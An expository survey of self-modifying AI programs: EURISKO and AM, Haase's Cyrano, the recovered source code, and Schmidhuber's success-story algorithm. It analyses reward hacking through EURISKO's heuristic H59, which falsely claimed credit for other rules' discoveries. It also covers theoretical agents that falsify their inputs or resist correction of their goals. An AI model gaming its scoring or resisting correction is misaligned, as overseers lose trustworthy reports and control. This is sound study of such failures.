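EURISKO spent about ten times as long on chip design as on Traveller. It searched for useful components for three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers. The program generated a device, worked out what the device did, compared that with functions it had stored, and rated the result.

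EURISKO at first combined basic elements such as electric fields and doped regions (areas of silicon with impurities added to change how they conduct). It quickly rediscovered some standard devices, including the MOSFET transistor. Lenat attributes this to the language he had given it, in which these devices were short expressions. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised the project, decided that this level of detail was too fine, so they switched to working with the paths that current takes through a device. Gibbons then tried to find ways to build anything promising.

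A systematic search at the new level happened to find a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. EURISKO then returned to heuristics, and rules that favored symmetry soon led to its best result, a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. When many are stacked, neighbors can share parts, so each needs only four regions of material.

Lenat considered this work very successful. He and Gibbons used the device as the basic building block of their designs, and EURISKO's rules about wiring and folding circuits were also useful. But the device came from a guided search through a space that people had chosen and then revised, and Lenat does not list symmetry among the rules that emerged from the project. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought this was the right level of difficulty, because the search would have been hopeless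 at one in a billion and the program unnecessary at one in five.

### The argument over AM

Other researchers had trouble working out what Lenat's programs had done. In January 1981 Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, sent Lenat comments on a draft about heuristics. Bobrow wrote that the draft "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results" (*Your Paper on Heuristics*, 1981). ARPA, the US military's research agency, was a major funder of AI.

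Ritchie and Hanna (1984) made a similar complaint about AM, the earlier program. They argued, with AM as their example, that AI researchers often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others with nothing solid to build on. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Much of the dispute was about whether AM worked as Lenat's thesis said. Lenat accepted several of the detailed points:

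| Problem with the thesis | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| It was unclear how AM stored and used the rules that suggest new tasks | They were in one long list, and AM ran them all whenever its best task had a low enough priority. He had moved them around from month to month |
| AM kept its rules about interest separate from those for calculating Worth | They belonged together, and he wished he had thought of it |
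| Some headings in the list of rules did not match the code | They were sloppy, and the critics had guessed the correct versions |
| Some rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, which AM seemed unable to check | AM ran the relevant rules twice and kept a detailed record of what had happened |
| AM's code blended some rules together | Rules that worked together sometimes shared one large block of code. Counted this way, AM had about 150 rules, not 243 |

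The last answer matters most for judging AM. The thesis presented 243 fairly simple rules in English, though some of the code behind them was long and complicated. Lenat insisted that he had described AM's control mechanism accurately but conceded that he had not described the rules in enough detail. If much of AM's skill was in those rules, an accurate account of the control mechanism would not be enough for anyone to rebuild the program or see where its discoveries came from.

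The critics also pointed to obscure steps in the code, some of which Lenat had called "hacks". If he had written these steps to lead AM to a particular result, the discovery would have been his. Lenat denied doing so, saying that "hack" was an unfortunate word for knowledge about writing Interlisp code and that none of this knowledge was specific to mathematics. But he agreed that the obscure steps were central to AM's success, because AM worked by creating and testing tiny Lisp programs.

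By then Lenat had a more modest view of that success. In *EURISKO* he wrote that AM's results look much more like a fluke given how closely Lisp fits mathematics. He also strongly agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general moral, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program. He did not try to answer their call for better standards of reporting.

Criticism of AM persisted. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its interesting behavior but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. This is slightly unfair to Lenat, who spent years on that question, though mostly by building another program. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) still found very little work by others that built on AM, and thought its performance had been difficult to reproduce or extend.

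### Haase's Cyrano

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, tried to reproduce EURISKO. He studied the published reports, talked to Lenat, and spent some hours using EURISKO at Xerox, then wrote a program called Cyrano. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986) reports that a prototype, which copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation, achieved about half of AM's reported results. This is evidence that AM's discoveries did not all depend on hidden details of its code, but it does not show the same for EURISKO's own results, such as the Traveller fleets or the new heuristics.

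Some of AM's discoveries were closer to its starting concepts than they looked. By Haase's count, the definition of multiplication was only one edit away and the definition of divisors was five. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and then identified primes as interesting. Each new concept gave AM new terms for its next definitions, so the program was changing the space it searched.

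The same process can stall. Suppose a program has 10 concepts and can combine any two of them. One round gives it about 100 combinations. To go beyond those, it must use the results as material for another round, which would give it about 10,000. Haase calls this the cycle of discovery. The cycle stops if the program can't analyze or combine its own new concepts. If it can, the number of possibilities soon grows so quickly that it needs good heuristics to choose among them.

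One of AM's rules defined a new concept for the overlap when some examples of one concept were also examples of another. For instance, AM found that some of the ways to factor a number were pairs, which led it to the primes. Since the overlap was an ordinary concept, AM could apply the same rule to it again.

By contrast, the rule that gave AM its numbers worked only once. It was called CANONIZE, and it started with two tests, p and r, where r was a looser version of p. It looked for a function f such that, for any x and y,

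r(x, y) is true exactly when p(f(x), f(y)) is true

In AM's case, p tested whether two lists were equal and r tested whether they were the same size. CANONIZE found a function that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. Both (A B C) and (D E F) became (T T T), so lists of the same size became equal. AM could then use lists of Ts as numbers, with (T T T) representing three.

Haase (1987) explains that this was a dead end because CANONIZE could recognize only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering their elements or deleting some. A list of identical Ts had no such structure left to find, so the rule could do nothing with the numbers it had created. AM also produced one sample list for each size without recording that it had sorted lists into groups by size. Lenat connected these samples to the general idea of number when he named the concept "Numbers".

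Haase's version of the rule defined the groups themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements. Cyrano could then study and divide these classes like any other concept. Haase expected this to lead to ideas such as fractions and modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, but Cyrano had not reached them by 1987. Haase did not yet have a tested method for deciding which new concepts to ignore.

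This account suggests a different remedy from Lenat's, which relied on heuristics that edit one another. Haase wanted to ensure from the start that every new concept was in a form the program could reuse. The program would still need to modify itself, because a heuristic that works well in one field may waste time in another. Haase also noticed that EURISKO's later rules for editing rules had become more like the general principles built into Cyrano.

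Haase thought Ritchie and Hanna's criticism was careful, but also typical of theorists judging experimentalists. Haase argued that AI needs people who can keep large, complicated programs running and learn from their behavior. Hardly anyone but Lenat had the chance to do this with EURISKO.

### The recovered source code

Lenat kept EURISKO's source code to himself, and in later decades he told people who asked that he had no copy. The code was found a few months after his death in 2023. On 24 November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame was chatting about a passage in Lenat's thesis that invites readers to "steal" AM and lists the files they would need. A search for those file names led to an online archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that earlier searches had missed Lenat's files because they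 were password protected during his lifetime. The files included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller.

Another user, seveno4, soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes. It runs on Medley Interlisp, a version of Lenat's old programming environment that volunteers have adapted for modern computers (Sengul, 2024). Anyone can now download EURISKO and start it with a few commands.

The recovery shows that EURISKO was a real, working program. It also lets researchers compare the code with Lenat's papers, which Ritchie and Hanna could not do for AM. Researchers could, for example, turn off the creation of new heuristics and see how much worse the program does. Nobody seems to have published such a study yet.

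Even a careful study might not settle how much credit EURISKO deserves for winning at Traveller. The code alone doesn't show which rules Lenat deleted or rewarded each morning, and the archived version may not be the one that won. A programmer who later worked for Lenat remembers that Lenat kept EURISKO at Xerox as a saved copy of the computer's entire memory and had been modifying it for three years, but that copy is probably lost.

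## The heuristic that credited itself with others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see at first what made it so good. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 fired and "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

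Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, so they could also change any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This was an exception to his design, in which heuristics could in principle edit even the control loops.

Lenat does not describe what the protected code did. Protecting only the scoring code would not have been enough, because H59, as he describes it, did not change that code. It put a false entry in a record, and the scoring code then processed the entry as usual. The protected code would also have had to control the record, for example by entering the name of whichever rule was running when the conjecture appeared.

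### How EURISKO recorded credit

Tasks on the agenda had a CreditTo list naming the heuristics responsible for them. When H1 applied to itself in Lenat's log of 20 March 1981, the new task's list read "CreditTo H1". H3 then picked a slot to change, and the resulting task's list read "CreditTo H3 H1".

Units also recorded their origins. The slot MyCreator named either the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had first produced it. Lenat wanted the program to be able to find patterns in these records, such as a regularity in everything one new heuristic had tried to do. Another slot, Creditors, listed the heuristics that had contributed to a unit.

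MyWorth, the score for a unit's usefulness to the program, depended partly on how many changes to the unit had been fruitful. Lenat's other considerations included how compact the unit was and how little processor time it had wasted, but he gives no formula. In the March log, the Worth of H1 rose from 705 to 707 between tasks 143 and 151, while EURISKO worked only on H1 and its variants. Credit for the new variants is a likely reason, though the log doesn't record one.

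Other things being equal, EURISKO selected heuristics with higher Worth scores over others, so they received more of the program's time. When H1 proposed a task, it set the task's priority by averaging its own Worth with that of the task's subject. Another rule suggested generalizing anything that had often succeeded, so a heuristic with an inflated record could also give rise to new heuristics.

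EURISKO also used these records to remove bad rules. H2, the rule that deleted sources of garbage once their Worth fell to 175 or less, began with the Creditors of newly created units. The part of its code printed in the log looked for creditors with a long enough record and no results that had ever been applied to anything, so a single applied result could keep a creditor from being selected.

Heuristics wrote some of the credit entries themselves. H1's code included an instruction to write "CreditTo H1" on each task it proposed, and EURISKO could edit that instruction like any other code. The printed version of one H1 variant names H1-2 instead.

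The log also contains a real case of misplaced credit. Five variants of H1 each proposed a task. Four of the tasks named the correct variant, but the one from H1-2 named H1 because the variant's edited code still contained its parent's name. H1 therefore received credit for its variant's proposal. The accident was harmless, but it shows that nothing checked whether the named heuristic had proposed the task.

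### How a useless rule can reach the top

A small invented example shows how signing other rules' work can pay. Suppose that three working heuristics, A, B and C, take turns making conjectures, and that a fourth, S, only adds its name to the good ones. All four start with a Worth of 500. After each conjecture, the program updates every heuristic whose name is on it:

- good conjecture: new Worth = 0.9 × old Worth + 100
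- poor conjecture: new Worth = 0.9 × old Worth

Each working heuristic makes three conjectures, one of which is good. Heuristic A makes its good conjecture on its first turn, B on its second and C on its third.

| Conjectures so far | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 450 | 550 |
| 6 | 495 | 505 | 405 | 595 |
| 9 | 446 | 455 | 465 | 636 |

S now has the highest Worth, although it has discovered nothing. Under this formula, a heuristic's Worth moves toward 1,000 times the fraction of conjectures carrying its name that are good. For A, B and C, that value is about 333. S adds its name only to good conjectures, so its Worth moves toward 1,000, rising from 500 to 999 after about 60 of them.

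Dividing the credit among all the heuristics named would not solve the problem. If each good conjecture added 50 points to its discoverer and 50 to S, the working heuristics would each settle near 167 and S near 500, still three times as high. A rule that deletes low scorers would remove A, B and C first. A better test is to switch S off and rerun the program. The same good conjectures would appear, so S deserves no credit for them.

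H59 may have been easy to notice because it was so successful. A score of 999 made Lenat look at the rule closely, and he might have taken much longer to examine a similar rule with a score of 700.

### A rule that condemned its own kind

Lenat calls a second case even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by EURISKO, a heuristic appeared under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate.

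The project had already considered a rule of this type. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a short project description, presents a hypothetical heuristic that destroys any unit requiring too many runtime statistics, and suggests that the heuristic might eventually destroy itself.

Lenat was right to call the outcome lucky. If EURISKO had 20 machine-made heuristics, including this rule, and deleted them in random order, it would delete nine or ten others on average before it reached this rule. If a person had written the same rule, it would not have applied to itself and could have deleted every heuristic the program had created.

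### What the evidence supports

The evidence for H59 is thin. No published run shows it working, and Lenat gives it one paragraph, which omits the rule's code, its date, the heuristics that produced it, and how many conjectures it added its name to. He also doesn't say how well the protected code worked. The story is still plausible, since EURISKO's credit records were easy to alter and Lenat had little reason to invent an embarrassing bug.

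It is also unclear whether H59 survives in the recovered code. Neither White_Flame's announcement of the find nor the instructions for running Lenat's program today mention the rule. Finding H59 in the files would let researchers see exactly what it changed, but its absence would prove little, because Lenat may have deleted it or kept it in another copy.

Later accounts differ from the paper. Johnson's 1984 article describes what is presumably the same rule, but says it searched new concepts rather than conjectures and wrote its name in their MyCreator slots. Lenat may have supplied this detail in conversation, though the paper doesn't confirm it. Victoria Krakovna's *Specification Gaming Examples in AI* (2018), a list of systems that met their objectives as stated but not as intended, describes a game-playing agent that gained points by falsely claiming authorship of valuable items.

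H59 was a single heuristic, not a game-playing agent, and Lenat does not connect it with any game. If he numbered heuristics in order, it probably came before EURISKO's work on Traveller, for which he added H61, H62 and H63 by hand. The Traveller units he prints date from June 1981.

The claim that EURISKO learned to cheat is also too strong, because the paper does not show that the program as a whole had a goal of raising Worth or that H59 contained any prediction about its own score.

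### Selection and choice

Two processes can produce behavior like H59's. Under selection, a program generates many variants and keeps those that score well, including any that raise their scores by corrupting the records. No part of the system needs to understand the scoring method or intend to exploit it. Under choice, an agent predicts how interfering with its evaluator would affect the outcome, and interferes because of that prediction.

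The difference would show if the programmer stopped giving credit for added signatures. A rule produced by selection would keep signing conjectures until its score fell and the program removed it. An agent that chose to sign them would stop when it learned of the change, and might look for another way to raise its score.

Selection is enough to explain H59. EURISKO varied its rules, scored them, and gave more time to those with high scores. How the variation produced H59 is unknown, but a heuristic for following up good conjectures may have lost its useful parts and kept the line that claimed credit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent that gamed one of its tests, combines selection with edits proposed by a language model.

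### Agents that can alter their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the choices of agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It would need unlimited computing power, so the results concern what an ideal agent would do, not what any existing program does.

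An agent of this kind has a history h of its past actions and observations, and a utility function u that assigns a value to each history. Leaving out the factor that limits how far ahead the agent looks, its value calculation is:

v(h) = u(h) + the highest v(ha) for any action a

v(ha) = Σ P(o | ha) × v(hao)

The first line adds the value of the present history to the value of the best available action. The second averages over the observations o that might follow, weighting each by P, the agent's estimate of its probability.

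Ring and Orseau then gave the agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and its environment. With each action, the agent can also supply a program for the box, which changes the next observation before the agent receives it. They compared four agents that differed in their utility functions:

| Agent | What it values | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward included in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
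| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that tell it more about its environment | Has no lasting reason to use it |

The first three agents can get what they value without achieving anything outside the box. The knowledge-seeking agent can't, because it values observations it could not have predicted, and it learns little from a box it has programmed itself.

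Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code is part of the environment, where something could read or change it. An agent that can give itself maximum reward only has to keep receiving it. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement learning agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to keep its code intact.

The delusion box changes the information that the utility function uses but leaves the function itself alone. H59 did much the same by falsifying the list of discoverers and leaving the scoring method unchanged. The agents in the paper, however, choose to use the box after working out its effects.

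### Agents that can change their goals

An agent might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most intelligent systems would avoid this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still pursues them. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

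In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. They define three agents, which differ in how they evaluate a change:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that changing itself will not affect its later behavior.
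- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how the change will affect its behavior.

The realistic agent calculates the value of an action as

E[u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …]

Here u₀ is the agent's current utility function, h₁ is its history after one step, h₂ is its history after two, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. E is the average over possible histories, given the policy the agent will follow after any change. Every term uses u₀, even if the agent will have a different utility function by then.

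Suppose an agent's current utility function gives 0.6 for each step of useful work and nothing for idling. The agent could adopt a new function that gives 1 whatever happens, in which case it would work for the present step and then idle forever. With γ = 0.9, the three agents assign these values:

| Agent | Keep the current function | Adopt the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
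| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent switches functions because it counts the easy points it will award itself later. The ignorant agent expects to keep working either way, so it is indifferent and may switch by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop working if it switched, so it keeps its current function.

Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will be just as good by its original utility function in the situations it actually meets. The agent has no incentive to change its goals in a way that worsens its behavior by its present standards. It may still make harmless changes, such as replacing one policy with another that works equally well.

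The proof assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's outward actions, not to its code or its current utility function. Without this assumption, the agent can gain by changing its goals. Suppose a trading partner can read the agent's code and offers a large reward, by the agent's present standards, for adopting a different utility function. If the reward is worth more than the expected loss from pursuing the new goals, the agent should accept. The proof also assumes that the utility function depends only on outward actions and observations, so the agent places no value on having a particular utility function for its own sake.

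Another assumption is that the agent reasons perfectly. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak (2021) dropped it in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They showed that if an agent sometimes chooses slightly worse actions than the best available, the damage from self-modification can grow exponentially, because the agent discounts future losses when it judges a change. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1.9 that occurs 50 steps from now counts as only 0.01 today, so a small error in judging a change can leave the agent with a much worse policy in the long run.

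Keeping the same goals is also undesirable if the goals are wrong. Soares and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that an agent would by default have reason to stop its programmers from correcting its utility function, because the correction would make it pursue different goals. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues guarantees only that changes are harmless by the agent's own standards, which may differ from its designers'.

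An agent that keeps its utility function can still falsify its inputs. If its goal were to maximize the Worth recorded in its own unit, it would have no reason to change that goal and could pursue it by adding its name to other rules' conjectures. To prevent such self-delusion, Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent first use its observations to build a model of the environment, then calculate utility from the state of that model. If the agent valued real discoveries, adding its name to another rule's discovery would not increase its utility, because its model would show that the other rule had made it. Hibbard acknowledges that the designers would have to specify in advance what to look for in a model the agent has not yet learned, so the method would not work in every environment.

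## The success-story algorithm: keeping only changes that raise the rate of reward

The success-story algorithm lets a program edit its own rules, often at random, and later undoes the edits unless the rate of reward has risen since. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the idea in Munich in 1994, partly in reaction to programs like EURISKO. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), he complained that earlier self-modifying systems either could not modify many essential parts of their behavior or had no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system.

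### From levels of learning to a single program

Schmidhuber first took up the problem in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that no small set of algorithms can account for learning, because different situations need different strategies. A learner should therefore treat every problem as at least two: solving it and improving its strategy for solving it.

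The thesis drew on EURISKO, Haase's Cyrano, neural networks and genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes random changes to the better ones, and tests the results. Schmidhuber wanted something smarter than random changes, so he proposed a second pool of programs that edit the programs in the first. Each editor would earn reward according to how well the programs it edited performed. A third pool would edit the second, and so on without limit.

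He came to find this hierarchy unnatural, and in the same thesis he tried to merge all the levels into one language whose programs could edit themselves. The tests showed no concrete case of self-reference, which he blamed partly on slow computers. He later said he had also lacked a good method of credit assignment.

In 1992 and 1993 Schmidhuber designed neural networks that could read and change their own connection weights while they ran. He trained the initial weights with gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method can get stuck on a mediocre solution, and it needs training sequences that the programmer can repeat exactly. Schmidhuber wanted a learner that runs only once, in a world that nobody resets.

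His answer was the self-modifying policy, in which one program contains both the instructions that act on the world and those that edit the policy. In one version, the policy is a row of 50 numbered cells, each holding a probability for each of seven values, all equal at first. When the program reaches a cell, it draws a value at random, treats it as an instruction, and draws the instruction's arguments from the cells that follow. Five of the instructions do arithmetic, move data, or jump back to the start. Another, IncProb, makes a chosen value more likely in a chosen cell.

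For example, IncProb(3, 3, 5) acts on cell 24, because 3 × 7 + 3 = 24. It raises the probability of the value 5 in that cell by 15%, then rescales the cell's probabilities to add up to 1. Because 5 is the code for IncProb itself, the program has made itself more likely to edit its policy whenever it reaches cell 24. No probability can fall below 0.001, so every instruction remains possible.

The 1994 version also had an instruction called GetP, which copied one of the program's own probabilities into its working memory, where other instructions could use it in calculations. Special memory cells held the current number of saved changes. The program could in principle base its next edit on this small self-model.

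### Saving, checking and undoing

The algorithm keeps a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The stack holds old probabilities and also checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to then. The procedure is:

1. Run the policy. Whenever an instruction is about to change some probabilities, first copy the old ones onto the stack.
2. When an evaluation is due, find the latest checkpoint. If there is none, add one and return to step 1.
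3. Work out the reward per unit of time since the latest checkpoint, and the same rate since the checkpoint before it. If there is only one checkpoint, use the rate since the program started for the second figure.
4. If the first rate is higher, add a new checkpoint and return to step 1.
5. Otherwise, restore all the probabilities saved since the latest checkpoint, remove that checkpoint, and return to step 2.

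Let t be the present time and R(t) the total reward from the start until t. Let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the times of the n checkpoints that survive the evaluation, from oldest to newest. Then

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < … < [R(t) − R(tₙ)]/(t − tₙ)

Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time since one of the checkpoints, and the first is the average over the program's whole life.

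Suppose a program makes its first change at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and its second at time 150, when the total is 22. A checkpoint precedes each change. At time 200 the total is 30, and the algorithm runs an evaluation:

| Counting from | Reward since | Time since | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |
| First change | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Second change | 8 | 50 | 0.16 |

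The reward rate since the second change is above the lifetime average of 0.15 but below the rate of 0.20 since the first change, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then compares the rate since the first change with the lifetime average and keeps the first change because 0.20 is more than 0.15.

The program earned a reward of 0.10 per unit of time before the first change, 0.24 between the two changes, and 0.16 after the second. The algorithm requires each stretch between surviving checkpoints to bring reward faster than the one before, but the last stretch brought it more slowly.

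The algorithm can also credit an early change for making later ones possible. If the total reward at time 200 had been 40, the rates would have been 0.20 overall, 0.30 since the first change and 0.36 since the second, and the algorithm would have kept both changes. The first change's rate would have risen from 0.24 at time 150 to 0.30, entirely because of reward that came after the second change. Schmidhuber wanted this effect because a change that only improves how the program learns may bring no reward until a later change uses it.

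Time spent learning counts when calculating the rate of reward. A clever but slow method of improving the policy therefore has to gain enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. In the 1994 version, even undoing a change takes time.

The program has some control over when evaluations happen. The seventh instruction, EndSelfMod, ends a series of edits and blocks further ones until a certain number of rewards have arrived, which triggers an evaluation. Schmidhuber gives two reasons for this control: rewards may come long after the edits that led to them, and two edits may help together although each would do harm alone. The program can't easily postpone evaluation forever, because EndSelfMod always keeps some probability of being executed and any delay without reward lowers the average reward rate.

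### Mazes and formulas

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) report the fullest tests in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They began with Levin search, a fixed learning method that tries many programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. If a round fails, the search doubles the time and tries again.

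They first ran Levin search alone on a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead, left or right was clear. Levin search found a shortest path after about 97 million steps. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, had still not succeeded after a billion steps. A third version of Q-learning, which received the agent's exact position, needed only about 695,000 steps. The maze suited Levin search because a program of four instructions could solve it.

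The success-story algorithm came in with a smaller maze that had seven goals. The learner first had to find the four easiest goals, ten times over, then five, then six, then all seven. An adaptive form of Levin search made the instructions in each successful program more likely in later searches. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran it with and without the success-story algorithm, after choosing the best learning rate for each. The table gives the steps, in thousands, that each method needed the first time it faced each set of goals:

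| Method | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive, with undoing | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Most of the gain over plain Levin search came from learning itself, but undoing bad changes cut the total for the whole run from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. It also made the learner much less sensitive to its settings. With undoing, the learner solved every task at all 95 learning rates tested, while the adaptive search alone failed on many goals unless the rate was low.

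Undoing earlier changes helped the algorithm reach the sixth goal. The shortest program for the fifth goal ended with a right turn, so success there made a right turn very likely as the fourth instruction. The best program for the sixth goal was the same except for a jump in that place. As time passed without enough reward, the algorithm undid some earlier changes, and the jump became likely enough for the search to find it.

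Old knowledge could also hinder the search. In another version, the researchers reset all the probabilities whenever the set of goals changed. This learner took longer over the whole run, at 1.05 million steps, but by the last round on each set it was searching more efficiently than the one that had kept its old probabilities.

In the maze experiments, the policy could not change the method that adjusted it. The self-modifying policy described earlier, which had IncProb among its instructions, instead received numbers x, y and z and had to compute a series of formulas, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. It earned a reward of 1 when its answer was correct to within 0.0001, and nothing otherwise. Harder formulas were introduced gradually as its performance improved.

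After about 100 million trials, the program could compute the last formula almost perfectly. Its most probable code subtracted twice to get x + y − z, squared the result three times, and jumped back to the start. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 edits it had made to itself were still in effect.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a program for the last formula, a billion times as many. This comparison favors their method, because random search would have to find the hardest formula without help from the easier ones. It would have been fairer to compare their method with an ordinary learning method given the same series of tasks, but they report no such test.

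It is also hard to tell how much the program learned about learning. IncProb became much more frequent early in the run and rarer near the end, when there was little left to learn. In the 1994 experiments, a few of the surviving edits changed the probability of EndSelfMod or of IncP, an earlier version of IncProb. These are signs that the program was adjusting its own learning, but nobody compared it with a version that could edit everything except the probabilities of those instructions.

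The 1994 report compares runs with and without self-modification. In a maze of 9 by 6 squares, the program took 12,637 time steps on average to reach the goal when its editing instructions had no effect. When they worked, the average had fallen to about 80 by the end. After an early record of 83 steps, the program found nothing better for more than 5 million steps, then broke its record six times in the next 2.4 million, reaching 32. Because the program cannot learn without editing instructions, the comparison shows only that the method works better than not learning.

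The most complicated task had two agents in a space of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open a second door to clear the way to the goal. The only reward came at the goal, with 5 points for the agent that touched it and 3 for its partner. At first, an agent reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average time to reach it fell by a factor of 60. Several versions of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

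### What the past record can and can't guarantee

After each evaluation, the inequality holds for every surviving checkpoint, in any environment. It describes only the recorded rewards and does not show that the changes caused the improvement. The program runs only once, so it cannot measure how much reward it would have earned without a given change. A program that never changes itself also satisfies the inequality, because it has no changes to test.

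Some changes will survive by luck. Suppose that each interval between evaluations brings a random amount of reward and that no change has any effect. The first checkpoint then has an even chance of surviving the second evaluation, because it survives if the second interval happened to bring more reward than the first. After n evaluations, the expected number of earlier checkpoints that survive is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This number keeps growing, but slowly, from about 6.5 after 1,000 evaluations to about 13 after a million.

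Schmidhuber (2011) says in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the method learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The program can wait longer, and a good waiting time should eventually increase its reward. But the experiment with formulas fixed the wait at five rewards, so it did not test whether a program would learn how long to wait.

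Delayed effects are harder to deal with. Schmidhuber jokes that you might be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago, with no chance of finding out why. The algorithm can undo a change at any later point in the program's life, but it must first undo everything above that change on the stack. A harmful old change can therefore stay for a long time underneath good new ones, and the reward they bring counts in its favor. The program could still reverse the old change with a new edit. In the 1994 experiments, the algorithm hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent surviving series of edits.

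Undoing a change restores the probabilities but does not reverse what the program did to its surroundings or its own working memory while the change was in force.

A changing environment can make the algorithm keep harmful changes or undo useful ones. Suppose a change cuts the program's success by 10%, and the environment then doubles every reward. The rate of reward rises by 80%, so the harmful change stays. If rewards fall instead, the algorithm undoes recent changes whether or not they caused the drop. If reward declines steadily no matter what the program does, the algorithm will undo every change. Schmidhuber defends this on the grounds that a program without other knowledge can't tell a change in the world from a delayed effect of its own actions. When the task changes, the algorithm removes the newest changes first and tends to keep those that help with both the old task and the new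 one.

The method guarantees little about future performance. It assumes that changes that have raised the rate of reward so far will continue to do so until the next evaluation. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that it may never find the best policy, that reward need not rise in every interval, and that they can't predict how fast a program will improve.

### Beyond the policy's reach

The policy can edit its probabilities, including those that control how it edits itself, but it can't edit the procedure that evaluates the edits. Schmidhuber calls this procedure "unmodifiable". The policy also can't edit the reward total, the clock, the saved values on the stack, the meanings of the instructions or the minimum probability. EURISKO's heuristics could raise their Worth by writing their own names in the credit records. A self-modifying policy has no instruction that writes to the reward total,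 so it can raise its score only by getting more reward from the environment.

That protection still leaves the designer responsible for what the environment rewards. If a faulty sensor gives reward for driving in circles, the algorithm will keep the changes that lead to it, and the inequality will still hold. Schmidhuber also suggests that an outside teacher who considers the current policy valuable could stop the algorithm from undoing it.

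Few researchers have pursued self-modifying policies. A review, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calls them a very ambitious form of learning to learn that nobody had yet scaled up to modern deep networks. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) took a smaller step in that direction by giving a self-modifying policy a neural network for perception and instructions for modifying that network. In mazes, a version with a more powerful network could learn to ignore the network's output where it was inaccurate.

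Schmidhuber's own objection was that the algorithm relies on statistical evidence and cannot ensure that a program makes the best possible changes. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, says this is why he designed the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is worthwhile before making it.

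## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

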